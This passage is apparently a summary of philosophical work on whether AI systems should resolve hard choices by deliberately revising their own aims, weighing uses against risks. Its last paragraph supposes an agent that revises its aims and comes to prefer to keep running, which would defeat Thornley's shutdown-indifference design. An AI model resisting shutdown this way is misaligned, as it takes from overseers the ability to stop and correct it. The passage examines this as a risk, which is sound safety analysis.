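Once a system has recognised a hard choice, it can ask a person, pick at random or try to resolve the choice itself. Wang uses "resolve" to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. If Sartre's student decided in this way to leave his mother and join the Free French, he would also be deciding what kind of person to be. Deleting the models that favour Barcelona would give the travel system a preference, but without deliberation.

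Wang thinks current AI systems can't do this. Some can modify their own reward functions, but only under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes. He is also unsure whether anyone should build a system that could. Such a system might be useful when nobody has time to step in and a random choice seems inappropriate. If we ever hold AI systems accountable for their decisions, we might also want those decisions to come from their aims rather than from chance. But a system that can revise its aims may adopt harmful ones, and its decisions may become harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs between values themselves.

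An agent that could resolve hard choices by revising its aims would be especially risky if its safety depended on Thornley's design. The design requires the agent to continue to lack a preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, however much it could achieve with more time. An agent able to revise its aims might decide that it would rather keep running.
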